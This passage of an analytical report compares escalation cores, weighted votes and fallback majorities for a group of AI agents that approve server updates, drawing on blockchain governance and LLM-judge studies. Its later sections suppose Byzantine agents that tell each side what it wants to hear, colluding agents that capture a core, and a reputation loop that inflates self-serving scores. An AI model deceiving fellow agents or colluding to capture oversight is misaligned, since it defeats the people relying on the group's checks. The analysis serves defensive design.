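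| Accuracy of each member | Right | Wrong | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 89.0% | 1.2% | 9.8% |
| 75% | 73.8% | 5.1% | 21.1% |
| 65% | 56.3% | 12.6% | 31.1% |

A single member with 85% accuracy would be wrong 15% of the time. The main benefit of having four members is that they rarely make a wrong decision, though the tradeoff is that they sometimes reach no decision at all.

A core of three that needs two votes to decide never ties. If each member is right 85% of the time, the core is right 93.9% of the time. A core of four that settles ties by coin toss has exactly the same accuracy, since it ties 9.8% of the time and the coin is right in half of those cases. The fourth member is therefore useful only if the company treats a tie as a warning and does something better than tossing a coin.

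The core looks most impressive when judged by the results of the whole process. As calculated earlier, a group of ten agents with 65% accuracy decides correctly 51.4% of the time, decides wrongly 2.6% of the time and deadlocks 46.0% of the time. If every deadlock goes to an independent core of agents with 85% accuracy, the whole process is right in about 92% of cases, wrong in about 3% and undecided in just under 5%. If the core's accuracy is only 65%, the process is right in 77% of cases, wrong in 8% and undecided in 14%.

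### Why escalated cases are harder

These calculations are too optimistic if the company measures the core's accuracy on ordinary cases. Suppose half of all updates are easy, so that each of the ten agents is right 90% of the time, and half are hard, so that each is right 65% of the time. The group stalls on 1.3% of the easy updates and 46.0% of the hard ones, so about 97% of the cases that reach the core are hard. A core member that is right on 95% of easy updates and 75% of hard ones is right on 85% of all updates, but on only slightly more than 75% of escalated ones, so the middle row of the table is a better guide than the top one.

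In *L-MAD* (2026), a study of agents debating legal questions, groups running on mid-tier models were about 70% accurate when their votes were unanimous, but only 48% accurate when they split, which happened on about a quarter of questions. The study measured only the debating groups' accuracy, and a core with better legal knowledge might find the same questions easier. For the company, a split vote is still a useful sign that a case needs more skill, and this sign is lost when debates push every agent to agree.

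### Fresh members and original voters

Even if escalated questions were no harder than others, a core drawn from the ten original agents would be less accurate than usual on them. Votes tend to stall when more agents than usual are wrong. If each agent is right 65% of the time overall, it is right only 53.7% of the time in votes that stall. A fresh agent with independent errors would still be right 65% of the time.

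The next table compares the two kinds of core on stalled votes. It assumes that the company picks the original voters by lot and that they keep their votes:

| Core of four, each member 65% accurate overall | Right | Wrong | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawn from the ten original voters | 33.9% | 21.7% | 44.4% |
| Four fresh agents with independent errors | 56.3% | 12.6% | 31.1% |

The original voters only repeat part of the evidence that did not settle the matter before. They would do better if a smaller group led them to study the update more closely, or if the company gave them new test results.

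New agents add an independent judgment only if they make different mistakes from the original ten. If the core is four more copies of the same model, they may share its blind spots. In the extreme case, where each agent is right 85% of the time and all four always give the same answer, the core never ties but is wrong 15% of the time, compared with 1.2% if their errors were independent.

The designers of the Space Shuttle faced the same problem with computers. During launch and landing, four computers ran identical flight software and could outvote one that broke down, but a programming error could have affected all four at once. A fifth computer therefore ran backup software written by a different contractor, and the astronauts could switch to it with a button. They never had to, so it was never tested in a real emergency. The backup also introduced a new kind of failure. In April 1981,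 a timing mismatch between the two sets of software delayed the Shuttle's first launch by two days.

The server company could similarly use models from different developers and give the core its own test results. It should also ask core members for an opinion before showing them the group's discussion. Kaesberg and colleagues found that agents were much less likely to challenge an answer after reading the discussion behind it.

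Language models also have weaknesses as judges that independence doesn't fix. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that even leading models judged answers to the same question inconsistently, depending on which pair of answers they saw. Asking a model to write its criteria first and apply them to every pair substantially reduced this inconsistency. The core could likewise specify what makes an update safe before it reads the arguments for and against this one.

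### When should the core overrule the group?

If three core members reject an update that six of the ten agents support, the company has two conflicting pieces of evidence. The economists Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, studied how to combine opinions when everyone wants the right answer but some people are better at finding it. The best rule is a weighted majority, and *Ranking of weighted majority rules* gives the weight for a member who is right with probability pᵢ as

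wᵢ = log(pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ)).

This assumes that the members' errors are independent, that both options are equally likely to be right beforehand, and that both kinds of mistake are equally bad.

The formula comes from multiplying odds. An agent with 65% accuracy is 0.65/0.35 = 1.86 times as likely to be right as wrong, so its vote multiplies the odds in favour of its choice by 1.86. A vote from an agent with 85% accuracy multiplies them by 5.67. Taking natural logarithms turns the multiplication into addition and gives weights of 0.62 and 1.73. An agent with 85% accuracy should therefore get as much weight as 2.8 agents with 65% accuracy.

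When the group splits six to four, four votes on each side cancel out, and the other two favour the update by 1.86² = 3.4 to 1. If a fresh core whose members are each 85% accurate then votes three to one against, its two surplus votes oppose the update by 5.67² = 32 to 1. The combined odds are about 9 to 1 against the update, so the core should prevail.

But if the core's members are only 65% accurate, their votes should count the same as everyone else's. Adding them gives seven votes for the update and seven against, so the evidence is balanced. Such a core would have good reason to overrule the six agents only if all four of its members agreed.

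If the core consists of four of the original ten agents, three core members and one other agent might oppose the update while one core member and five others support it. For the core's three-to-one decision to outweigh the six-vote majority, one core member must count for more than two other agents, which requires core members to be right more than 77.5% of the time. *Conditions for the optimality of simple majority decisions in pairwise choice situations* studies the general question of when a group should follow a majority of its most competent members and ignore the rest.

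If the core splits two to two and its members are equally accurate, their votes cancel out. Weighing the votes then favours whatever the six agents wanted, which is an argument for falling back to a majority vote next.

The theory also shows why giving all authority to one expert is rarely justified in a group of similar agents. Nitzan and Paroush's *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of a Correct Decision* identifies when majority voting, a single expert or a rule between the two is best. If nine agents are each right 65% of the time, a tenth agent should be able to overrule all of them only if it is right more than 99.6% of the time.

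The answer changes when skill varies widely. *Expert rule versus majority rule under partial information* (1993) found that, under certain assumptions about how skill varies, following the single best expert was much more likely to be optimal than simple majority voting, especially in large panels. This compares only two rules, so a weighted vote may still be better than either. The expert rule also requires someone to know which member is the expert, and the earlier example of twenty past decisions shows how easily a company can get that wrong.

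Johnson's reputation weights give skilled agents less influence than this theory recommends. If r were a true measure of accuracy, an agent with 0.85 would get only 1.3 times the weight of an agent with 0.65, instead of 2.8 times. An agent that guesses would still get a weight of 0.5, although its vote contains no information. But when the accuracy figures are unreliable, the flatter weights limit the damage from overrating an agent.

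A small group of good judges can be a sensible compromise between one expert and the whole crowd. Mannes, Soll and Larrick called this a "select crowd". In simulations and 90 existing datasets, they found that crowds of five knowledgeable judges were very accurate under a wide range of conditions. *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?*, from Duke's Fuqua School of Business, presents the select crowd as an alternative for when one can rank the available opinions.

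That result supports a core of about the size the server company uses, but it comes from averaging numbers. Suppose the best period for testing an update is five days. If one member wants three days and another wants seven, their average is right. *The Social Psychology of the Wisdom of Crowds* explains that independent errors are more likely to fall on both sides of the truth, so they partly cancel out. A yes-or-no vote on installing the update cannot benefit from averaging in this way.

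### People as the core

People are an obvious choice for a fresh core because they don't share the agents' training. They may also know things the agents don't, for example that the company expects its busiest day of the year tomorrow. Their main weakness is that they have limited time.

If the ten agents hold 50 votes a week and stall on 46% of them, 23 cases reach the core. If four reviewers each spend half an hour on every case, they would spend 46 hours a week in total. The company could instead ask three reviewers first and call the fourth only if they disagree. If each reviewer is 85% accurate, the first three would all agree in 62% of cases, which would reduce the total to about 39 hours. A mediator agent that settled half the cases would save more time.

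Reviewers with too many cases may start approving whatever the larger side wants. Suppose six agents support a faulty update. Four attentive reviewers who are each right 85% of the time would approve it only 1.2% of the time. If two of them approve automatically, the update needs one mistaken vote from the other two, and its chance of approval rises to 28%. If three approve automatically, it always passes, so escalation gives the same result as a majority vote but takes more human work.

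Ruan and Zhang consider it infeasible for people to inspect every connection in a system of software services when there are far more than a thousand, so reviewers depend on software to choose what they see. Ruan's working paper proposes three levels of alert, from advice to an emergency stop, partly to reduce fatigue among the people who monitor agents. Neither paper measures how many cases a person can review before their decisions get worse. Ruan and Zhang also warn that the simulated adjudicator in their experiment will be more consistent than real people.

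The available measurements cover only parts of the problem. Most of the deployed agents surveyed in *Measuring Agents in Production* took at most ten steps before a person had to intervene, so agents already need people's attention often. The two human raters in *Agreement Is Not Validity* agreed only moderately at first, so even attentive human reviewers may split over hard cases much as the agents did.

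People are also sometimes unavailable. If a five-member panel needs every member to act, one absence prevents a decision, and anything the system has frozen stays frozen. The server company can reduce this risk by naming deputies and setting a deadline for the core's answer. It must also decide in advance what happens to the update if that deadline passes.

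## How does a trusted core become centralised or captured?

The server company's core of four is meant only to settle votes that the ten agents cannot, but it can gain much more power. The group may become unable to work without a few members. People may call more and more questions deadlocked so that the core decides them. Core members may earn status from outcomes they determine themselves. An outsider may also capture the core by bribing its members, breaking into them or owning them. Unlike capture, centralisation can happen without any wrongdoing.

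### Dependence on a few members

A small core is unavailable more often than a large group. If each agent is available 95% of the time, independently of the others, at least seven of the ten agents are available 99.9% of the time, but at least three of the four core members only 98.6% of the time. The core is therefore unable to decide 1.4% of the time, about 14 times as often as the full group.

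A group can also depend on a few members even when every member's vote formally counts the same. Stellar is a payments blockchain, a shared record kept by many computers. Computers called validators agree on new entries. Each operator lists the validators it trusts, and its own validator accepts an entry only when enough of the listed validators do. In *Is Stellar As Secure As You Think?*, Kim, Kwon and Kim (2019) collected these lists and calculated what would happen if particular validators failed.

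On 8 January 2019, 18 of Stellar's 62 validators were offline. The network could survive one more failure, but it would stop if any two of the three validators belonging to the Stellar Development Foundation, the non-profit that supports the network, also failed. With 20 validators down, another 28 would not have enough trusted partners to continue. Losing those would stop 12 more, and then the last two. In a network where every validator lists all the others and two-thirds must agree, an attacker would have to disable about a third of the validators to stop it. On Stellar, disabling two of the 44 active validators, or 4.5%, was enough.

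Nobody designed the network to work this way. Stellar doesn't pay validators, so few organisations ran one, and operators tended to list well-known names or business partners. Every list included at least one of the foundation's validators. Operators also rarely revised their lists. When Kim and colleagues checked them weekly for a month, 53 of the 62 never changed.

The server group could develop the same weakness. The rule would still count ten equal votes, but if the other nine agents won't vote until they have read the security agent's report, a crash of that agent would stop the vote.

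Stellar has since become less dependent on the foundation. Rice's *Decentralization, double time* describes how the foundation encouraged operators to add four other organisations to their lists in 2019. On 15 May that year, several of the newly recommended organisations took their validators offline for maintenance at the same time, and the network halted for 67 minutes. Calculations like the one above don't account for this risk because they assume that failures are independent.

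The core then grew to seven organisations, which *The Sum of Its Parts* (2020), an analysis of networks like Stellar, confirmed from daily records. Each organisation runs three validators, any two of which can represent it. The network needs agreement from five of the seven:

| Date | Core | Failures that stop the network |
|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | The foundation | Two of its validators |
| Early 2020 | 7 organisations | 3 organisations |
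| Goal for the end of 2025 | 13 organisations | 5 organisations |

According to Rice, the network had not halted again by the time he wrote, even when the foundation's own validators had problems for a day. The foundation was still recruiting in 2026, when its *MoneyGram, Figure Markets, and Range to Help Secure the Stellar Network* announced three new core members, due to join fully by mid-August. If they expanded the core from seven members to ten, a two-thirds rule would require seven to agree, the same threshold as in the server group.

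Stellar's core still has a good deal of control over who joins it. The seven organisations agreed to list only one another, so they can add entries without anyone else's agreement. In *The company you keep*, Fernández da Ponte responds to the objection that this resembles a network run by permission. He argues that the foundation cannot appoint a core member because each existing operator decides for itself whether to trust a newcomer. But this also means that newcomers need the approval of current members.

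The members may also depend on one source of information. Barry, in *From Passive Upgrades to Active Governance on Stellar*, writes that operators often rely heavily on the foundation to explain changes and frame the decision. Seven organisations can therefore vote separately after hearing only one account of the question. In the server company, whoever summarises escalated cases for the core would have similar influence.

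### Emergency powers that grow with use

If a core settles urgent questions quickly, people will want to give it other questions too. The server company might start by escalating deadlocked votes on security updates, then add votes that are merely slow, and later any question likely to cause an argument. Each step would save time, so the core could gain power without anyone seeking it.

Several blockchain communities have given small groups emergency powers and published records of how those groups used them. Arbitrum is a network that processes transactions for Ethereum, a larger blockchain, and its token holders govern it by vote. Under *The Amended Constitution of the ArbitrumDAO*, a software change normally takes at least 42 days, including waiting periods in which users who object can withdraw their money. In a security emergency, nine of the twelve elected members of the Security Council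 can change the software immediately.

The council used this power in April 2026, after a theft of about $292 million from a cryptocurrency service called Kelp DAO. Arbitrum's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) explains what it did:

1. It replaced one of the network's programs with a version that could send a transaction in another account holder's name.
2. It sent a transaction in the thief's name, which moved the money to an address from which only Arbitrum's governance can release it.
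3. It restored the original program.

All three steps took effect as a single operation. The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026) values the frozen ETH at about $71.1 million, nearly a quarter of what the thief took.

The case for the freeze is that the thief could have moved the money within minutes, long before a 42-day procedure ended. The council also didn't decide who should receive the money. ForkLog's *Arbitrum freezes 30,766 ETH amid probe into Kelp hack* (2026) reports that, according to Arbitrum, law enforcement had provided information about the thief's identity.

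The objection to the freeze is that the council could use the same method on anyone's account. On Arbitrum's forum, several people who praised the freeze asked what would stop the council from using it in a less clear case, and who may ask the council to act. The constitution limits emergency actions to a "true security emergency" and gives the example of a critical vulnerability that threatens one of Arbitrum's chains. One forum user wrote that this theft had begun in a bridge, a system for moving assets between blockchains. If so, the council used its emergency power on a theft that didn't involve a flaw in Arbitrum itself. That may have been sensible, but it makes further extensions of the council's power easier to justify.

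Validators on Sui, another blockchain, faced a similar choice in May 2025, when an attacker took more than $200 million from an exchange called Cetus. They stopped processing transactions from the attacker's addresses, which froze roughly $160 million. The network then voted on a software change that would recover the money without the attacker's signature, and about 90% of the voting power supported it. The vote gave the recovery a public mandate that the freeze had lacked. But critics had objected mainly to the validators' power to freeze funds at all, since they could agree to use it against any other user.

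Stellar's validators turned occasional freezes into a permanent power. In October 2025, they quarantined data damaged by a software bug one day after its discovery, according to Stellar's *Final Comment Period* (2025). They intervened again in February 2026 after an attack on a financial application on the network. In May 2026, they approved an upgrade that lets them freeze accounts by an ordinary vote. Barry suggests that emergency tools might also cover cases where slowing or pausing some activity would be better than letting damage spread.

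Stellar Development Foundation's *Quorum Freeze (CAP-77)* defends the power to freeze accounts on the grounds that anyone can see which accounts are frozen, validators can reverse a freeze, and a freeze needs as many votes as any other change to the network. Validators can also act within minutes, while an emergency software release takes hours. The foundation acknowledges that validators still have to agree on when a freeze is justified. Barry argues that it is better to create such tools in advance, when people can debate their limits calmly, than to improvise during an attack. Stellar's record so far shows that the power has grown but doesn't show that anyone has misused it.

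Governments have a longer record. *Emergencies* (2022), by the economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt, compares how countries fared after natural disasters under different constitutional rules for emergencies. Adjusted for the severity of the disaster, death tolls were higher in countries whose constitutions gave the executive more emergency powers. Human rights also suffered more where it was easier to declare an emergency. Bjørnskov and Voigt had not expected the result on deaths. They think the most plausible explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext for gaining power.

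A comparison between countries can't establish this, because countries that give their leaders broad emergency powers may differ in other ways that also affect deaths, such as corruption or weak public services. A company with ten software agents is also very different from a country. Still, the finding on human rights is a reason to make deadlocks hard to declare, and to keep that decision away from those who would gain power from it.

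### The reputation loop

Suppose the company follows Johnson's rules. It then draws its core from agents with high reputations, and an agent's reputation rises when its vote matches the final decision. The core makes that decision in escalated cases, so its members help determine their own reputations.

A small example shows how strong this effect can be. All ten agents are right 65% of the time. Three of them run on the same model and always give the same answer, while the other seven make independent errors. The three hold seats in the core of four and keep their original votes, so they decide every escalated case. The company calculates reputation as in Johnson's design, which here means (matches + 1) / (cases + 2). After 20 escalated cases, the expected results are:

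| | Three agents with the same model | The other seven |
|---|---|---|
| Right in escalated cases | 33% | 59% |
| Vote matched the final decision | 100% | 33% |
| Average reputation | 0.95 | 0.34 |

The three agents have by far the best reputations, but they were wrong in two-thirds of these cases. A vote stalls only if neither side reaches seven. When the three are right, they need just four more votes. The other seven agents usually supply them, and the case then never reaches the core. Most stalls therefore happen when the three are wrong and the others outnumber them but fall short of seven votes.

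Counting ordinary votes as well narrows the reputation gap but doesn't close it. About 20 of 50 votes would stall, and after all 50 the three core agents would have reputations of about 0.96 and the other seven about 0.56, even though all ten are equally accurate overall. When the company next selects a core by reputation, it will choose the same three agents. If it used the scores from the table as voting weights, the three would hold 54% of the total weight and could also win ordinary votes that need only a weighted majority.

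Johnson includes some useful precautions besides capping each agent's weight. A panel that excludes the original reviewers hears any challenge to an accepted item. If the item is withdrawn, every agent that approved it loses a lot of reputation. But an agent whose challenge fails also loses reputation, so a panel that sides with the core would punish the core's critics.

In Johnson's simulation, reputation stayed fairly evenly spread. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all agents have equal reputation and close to 1 when one agent has nearly all of it, was 0.105 in the moderate scenario. Without a cap meant to stop agents from farming reputation, it rose to 0.124 and precision improved by 1.2 percentage points. These figures provide little evidence about the loop, because the simulation had no arbiters that could raise their own scores.

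The company can break the loop by scoring agents on results that the core doesn't control, such as whether the servers failed in the week after an update. If no such result exists, it can leave the case out of the scores. Scoring agents this way matters more if reputation has other uses. *The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) proposes that agents use reputation as collateral for financial transactions, which would let a core profit from inflating its own scores.

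### Capture by bribery, break-in or ownership

An attacker who wants the company to install a faulty update must control seven votes in the whole group but only three in the core. The next table compares the two, assuming that the question has already reached the core:

| Method | Three of four core members | Seven of ten agents |
|---|---|---|
| Bribes of £10,000 per agent's owner | £30,000 | £70,000 |
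| Separate break-ins, each with a 5% chance of success | 1 in 2,100 | 1 in 12 million |
| One attack on a flaw that all agents share, with a 5% chance of success | 1 in 20 | 1 in 20 |

Handing a decision to the core makes a successful break-in thousands of times as likely if the agents are well separated. If they all share the same flaw, a large group is no safer than a small one. A shared owner has a similar effect, since a firm that operates three core members can control them without bribing or attacking anyone.

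Blocking the core's decisions is even easier, because three of its four members must agree. An attacker who wants to keep a security hole open needs only two members to withhold agreement.

A captured core may also be able to protect itself. ENS, a service that gives readable names to blockchain addresses, has a council that can cancel malicious proposals if four of its eight members agree. ENS DAO, the organisation that governs the service, acknowledges in its documentation that someone who controlled the whole council could still expel other signers and cancel every proposal, including one to abolish the council.

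### Limits on power and time

Narrow powers are meant to keep use of the core from growing and to limit the damage if it is captured. The ENS council can stop proposals but cannot spend the organisation's money, so an attacker who captured it could do much less than one who captured Arbitrum's council. Restricting the server company's core to options the agents submitted would have a similar effect. To prevent the problem ENS describes, the company should also exclude the core from decisions about its own membership, its own powers and what counts as a deadlock.

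Software has to enforce these limits. Arbitrum's constitution limits when the council may act, but the council can technically change the software at any time with nine signatures.

An expiry date can end a power without a vote. After two years, anyone can remove the ENS council's power to cancel proposals. This doesn't require a proposal, so a captured council can't block it by cancelling one. Expiry is a much weaker safeguard when the holders of a power can renew it. Fixed terms for core members are limited in a similar way, because the three agents in the reputation example would win their seats back if the company selected the next core by the same scores.

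A delay between decision and action gives other people time to stop a captured core. Arbitrum's constitution now requires nine of the council's twelve members to approve a routine change, up from seven in an earlier arrangement that Tally describes. The change then goes through the same waiting periods as one that token holders have approved, which gives users time to withdraw their money. The server company would need an equivalent, such as an engineer who receives a warning and can cancel the update. But waiting a week to close a security hole could allow the harm that escalation was supposed to prevent.

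### Approval, removal and public reasons

Later ratification lets the core act quickly while the wider group keeps the final say. It works well for freezes like Arbitrum's, which hold a situation in place until people have time to vote. It is harder to apply to a deadlock, because the group that would have to ratify the decision has already failed to agree.

Suppose the core approves the update and the ten agents are still split six to four. If the decision needs seven votes to remain in force, it lapses and the deadlock returns. If it takes seven votes to cancel the decision, the four opponents can't do so, and the six supporters couldn't have cancelled a rejection either. The company could let six votes confirm or cancel the decision, but then a simple majority would effectively settle the deadlock. It could also have someone outside the group ratify the decision, such as the engineer who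 oversees the servers.

The threat of removal is meant to deter capture. Arbitrum's token holders can dismiss a council member if turnout is high enough and at least five-sixths of the votes cast support it. Nine council members can also remove a colleague and appoint a replacement, who serves until the next election for that seat. This deals quickly with one compromised member, but nine colluding members could use it to replace the other three. Removal by token holders may also come too late, because a captured council can change the software immediately.

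Removing members can make a core more dependent on those who remain. On a twelve-member council that still needs nine signatures, three empty seats give every remaining member a veto. In the server company's core, one empty seat has the same effect unless a deputy fills it.

Publishing the core's reasons for its decisions helps most against growing use of the core, because it leaves a record that outsiders can check. Arbitrum DAO requires its council to publish a report after every emergency action. Published reasons are less reliable against capture, since a language model can easily write a convincing justification for a bad decision.

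Simple counts are harder to manipulate. At the stall rate calculated earlier, about 23 of the server group's 50 weekly votes should reach the core. By chance, 30 or more would reach it in only about 3% of weeks. If that happens repeatedly, either the questions have become harder or someone is escalating cases that the group could have decided.

### Separate owners and models

Limiting how many core members share an owner helps prevent capture. Arbitrum's constitution recommends that no more than three council members be associated with one organisation or group of organisations. Nine of the twelve members must agree to a decision, so it takes four to block one. By the same reasoning, no owner should have more than one of the server company's four core members, because two can block a decision.

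The company should apply the same limit to models. This would also weaken the reputation loop, because the three identical agents in the example could hold only one seat between them and would no longer decide every escalated case. Johnson points out that open participation makes it more likely that reviewers use different models but doesn't guarantee it, and his design doesn't formally require diversity.

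These limits work only if the company can identify who really owns each agent. Creating another software agent costs almost nothing, so one party could present several agents as separate members. To reduce this risk, Stellar requires core validators to identify themselves publicly, and Arbitrum checks council candidates. Models with different names may also share training data or mistakes, so the company should test whether they fail on different questions.

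### Choosing the core by lot

Choosing the core by lottery is meant to stop both the reputation loop and attempts to arrange the membership in advance. Past scores don't affect the draw, and if the company draws the core only after a vote has stalled, nobody knows beforehand which agents to bribe.

Chance can still favour colluding agents. Suppose four of the ten agents collude. There are 210 ways to draw a core of four, of which 24 include exactly three colluders and one includes all four. The colluders can therefore decide the case in 25 of 210 draws, or 11.9%. They can block a decision far more often, because they need only two seats:

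| Draw | Colluders can decide | Colluders can block |
|---|---|---|
| Four members from ten agents, three must agree | 11.9% | 54.8% |
| Five members from ten agents, four must agree | 2.4% | 73.8% |
| Four members from eight qualified agents, including all four colluders | 24.3% | 75.7% |

A larger core with a higher threshold makes capture much less likely but lets colluders block decisions more often. It is therefore a good choice if a wrong decision would be far worse than another stall.

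The company must also decide how often to draw. If it draws once for the whole year, the colluders have an 11.9% chance of controlling the core all year. If it draws again for each case, they control 11.9% of cases on average, but have a 72% chance of controlling at least one of the next ten. Drawing for each case is better when the company can reverse a bad decision. When a single captured decision could do lasting harm, such as deleting all customer records, frequent draws give the colluders more chances to cause it.

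Drawing the core by lot can lose a great deal of expertise. Suppose four of the ten agents are experts that are right 85% of the time, and the other six are right 65% of the time. If errors are independent, an appointed core of the four experts is right in 89.0% of cases and wrong in 1.2%, as calculated earlier. A core drawn by lot from all ten is right in 70.5%, wrong in 6.1% and tied in 23.4%. Both would do worse on escalated cases, which are harder than average.

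The company could require agents to pass a test before they enter the lottery. If every agent in the draw were right 85% of the time, a random core would be as accurate as the appointed one. But a test also shrinks the pool, and if two honest agents fail while all four colluders pass, the chance of capture roughly doubles (last row of the table). Whoever writes the test also gains influence over the core, so the company should not give that job to current core members or their owners.

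## What does a fallback majority gain and give up?

A fallback majority lets the server company end most deadlocks without giving any agent special authority. If the vote with a threshold of seven fails, six votes are enough, so the six agents that want the update can approve it. The company doesn't have to choose a core or monitor how its members use their power. But every decision the fallback adds passes narrowly, and six agents that always vote together can pass any proposal without the others' support.

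### Equal votes

The best-known argument for simple majority rule comes from the mathematician Kenneth May. In 1952, he asked which rules for choosing between two options satisfy four conditions:

- Every possible combination of votes has a result, which may be a tie.
- All voters count equally, so the result stays the same if two agents trade votes.
- Both options count equally, so the result reverses if every agent switches sides.
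- One vote can break a tie. If an option is tied or ahead and an agent moves towards it, that option wins.

May proved that only simple majority satisfies all four conditions. Because voters count equally, only the totals matter. If ten agents split five to five, the result must be a tie. Switching every vote would have to reverse any win, but the totals would still be five to five, so the result would also have to stay the same. If one agent then changes sides, the tie-breaking condition makes the side with six votes win, and it keeps the larger side ahead at seven to three and beyond.

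Other rules give up at least one of these properties. An appointed core gives some agents more say than others. With a threshold of seven, a six-to-four vote fails just as a five-to-five one does, so a single vote can't break the tie. If the company counts every failed vote as a rejection, the threshold also favours leaving the servers alone. The fallback matches May's rule only when all ten agents vote. With one absent, simple majority would let five votes beat four, but the fallback would still require six.

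May's conditions concern fairness, not accuracy. His theorem also covers only two options, and with three, a threshold of six allows cycles.

With a fallback majority, blocking a decision takes five agents instead of four. If each agent is right 65% of the time and errors are independent, stalls fall from 46.0% of votes to 15.4%. The remaining stalls are five-to-five ties, which need an eleventh agent or another step, such as the coin toss described earlier.

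### Two decisions at once

The fallback also gives up protection against conflicting decisions, which was the original reason for requiring seven votes. Two majorities of six may share only two members, so the group can withstand one Byzantine agent instead of three.

Suppose two agents are Byzantine and the eight honest ones split four to four on an update. The Byzantine agents tell the honest supporters that they support the update and the honest opponents that they oppose it. Each side counts 4 + 2 = 6 votes for its own position, a majority of the ten, and acts on it.

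A decision under the old rule can also conflict with one under the new rule. A group of seven and a group of six may share only 7 + 6 − 10 = 3 members, and all three may be Byzantine. This is another reason to close the strict vote before the fallback begins.

A shared public record that accepts one vote from each agent removes this danger, just as a reliable vote counter does. But the company must run the record itself or use a system that the ten agents don't control. If the agents maintained the record by voting with a threshold of six, they could approve two different versions of it.

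Agents can approve a bad proposal even when the record is perfect. In *The Honest Quorum Problem*, He and Yu (2026) describe an operator who asks for permission to change a production system. Every agent that checks the request sees the same evidence, votes once and follows the protocol, and enough of them approve. Yet the change breaks a rule that keeps parts of the system separate. He and Yu call such a mistake an epistemic fault and the general difficulty the "honest quorum problem".

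Their analysis adds two numbers to the usual limit on Byzantine agents. Let e be the largest number of honest agents that might approve the same bad proposal, and u the largest number that might fail to support a good one. A bad proposal can't pass if q > f + e. A good one can pass, even if the Byzantine agents withhold their votes, if q ≤ N − f − u. For the server group, this gives:

| Byzantine agents | Wrong approvals it can absorb, threshold of seven | Wrong approvals, threshold of six | Missing approvals it can absorb, threshold of seven | Missing approvals, threshold of six |
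|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

With the fallback, the group can tolerate one more missing approval but one fewer wrong approval. Whether this helps depends on which mistake the agents tend to make.

He and Yu also propose a fallback, but theirs makes decisions harder to reach. When a group's error estimates are out of date, they would either raise the threshold to N − f (seven here if f = 3) or send requests to people.

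### How much does a six-to-four vote prove?

A simple formula gives the accuracy of a majority vote if each agent is right with probability p, the agents' errors are independent, and both options are equally likely to be right before the vote.

Suppose a agents vote to install the update and b vote against. If installing is right, the probability of exactly these votes is pᵃ(1 − p)ᵇ. If installing is wrong, the probability is (1 − p)ᵃpᵇ. Dividing the first expression by the second gives the odds that installing is right:

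odds = (p / (1 − p))ᵃ⁻ᵇ

The exponent is the winning margin. At p = 0.65, where each extra vote multiplies the odds by 1.86, as before, the results are:

| Vote | Margin | Odds that the majority is right | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6–4 | 2 | 3.4 to 1 | 77.5% |
| 7–3 | 4 | 11.9 to 1 | 92.2% |
| 8–2 | 6 | 41 to 1 | 97.6% |
| 9–1 | 8 | 142 to 1 | 99.3% |
| 10–0 | 10 | 488 to 1 | 99.8% |

For a given margin, group size doesn't affect the strength of the evidence. A vote of 51 to 49 provides the same evidence as one of six to four or two to none.

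When all ten such agents vote, the fallback adds only six-to-four decisions, because wider margins already pass under the strict rule. The majority is right in 77.5% of those six-to-four decisions. The rate across all decisive majorities is 88.8%, which overstates the fallback's accuracy because it includes the wider margins.

The fallback majority still does better than a core that adds nothing new. With the fallback, the whole process is right in 75.1% of cases and wrong in 9.5%. If the company instead sends stalled votes to four of the original ten agents, chosen at random, the process is right in 67.0% of cases and wrong in 12.6%, because the core ignores six of the votes already cast.

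The formula is misleading when one option is more likely to be right from the start. If nine out of ten updates are safe, the odds that a given update is safe are 9 to 1 before the vote. A 6-to-4 vote against it lowers those odds to 9/3.4, or about 2.6 to 1. The update still has about a 72% chance of being safe, so the majority would probably be rejecting a good update.

Difficult questions cause a different error. In the earlier example, agents were right 90% of the time on the easy half of the updates and 65% of the time on the hard half. A designer who put the average, 77.5%, into the formula would expect a six-to-four majority to be right 92% of the time. It would be right only 78% of the time, because nearly all six-to-four votes are on hard updates.

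### Ten agents, two or three opinions

The assumption of independent errors is the least realistic of the three. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. The mistakes of more accurate models matched more often, even when the models came from different companies. Better models may therefore make votes more reliable but not more independent.

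Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how much such a group is worth. Nine models from seven developers judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people and converted the average correlation φ between the models' errors into a number of effective votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

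With k = 9 models and φ = 0.391, this gives 9/4.13 = 2.2 votes. Ten server agents with the same correlation would also count as about 2.2 votes, and no number of agents could count as more than 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

The panel agreed with the human majority in 72.0% of cases. Kohli calculated that independent models with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. Even unanimous verdicts were right only 90.9% of the time. However, Kohli deliberately included many sentences on which people disagreed, so some of the models' "errors" may be reasonable readings.

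Other measurements vary, but none comes close to independence. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic labelling for online shops, found that 21 judges were worth about 2.6 independent votes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts from GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 typically for human forecasters.

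A majority can then do worse than its best member. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. At least one model knew the answer to 98.4% of them, but those that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average:

| Test | Voters | Accuracy of the majority | Accuracy of the best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, sentence pairs, first collection | 9 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
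| Kohli, sentence pairs, second collection | 9 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Kohli, choosing the likelier explanation | 9 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* | 15 | 84.3% | 90.5% |

To use only the best model, a company would have to know in advance which one it is. *SynthAVE* also reports a case where the panel outperformed every individual judge, so correlated votes still have some value.

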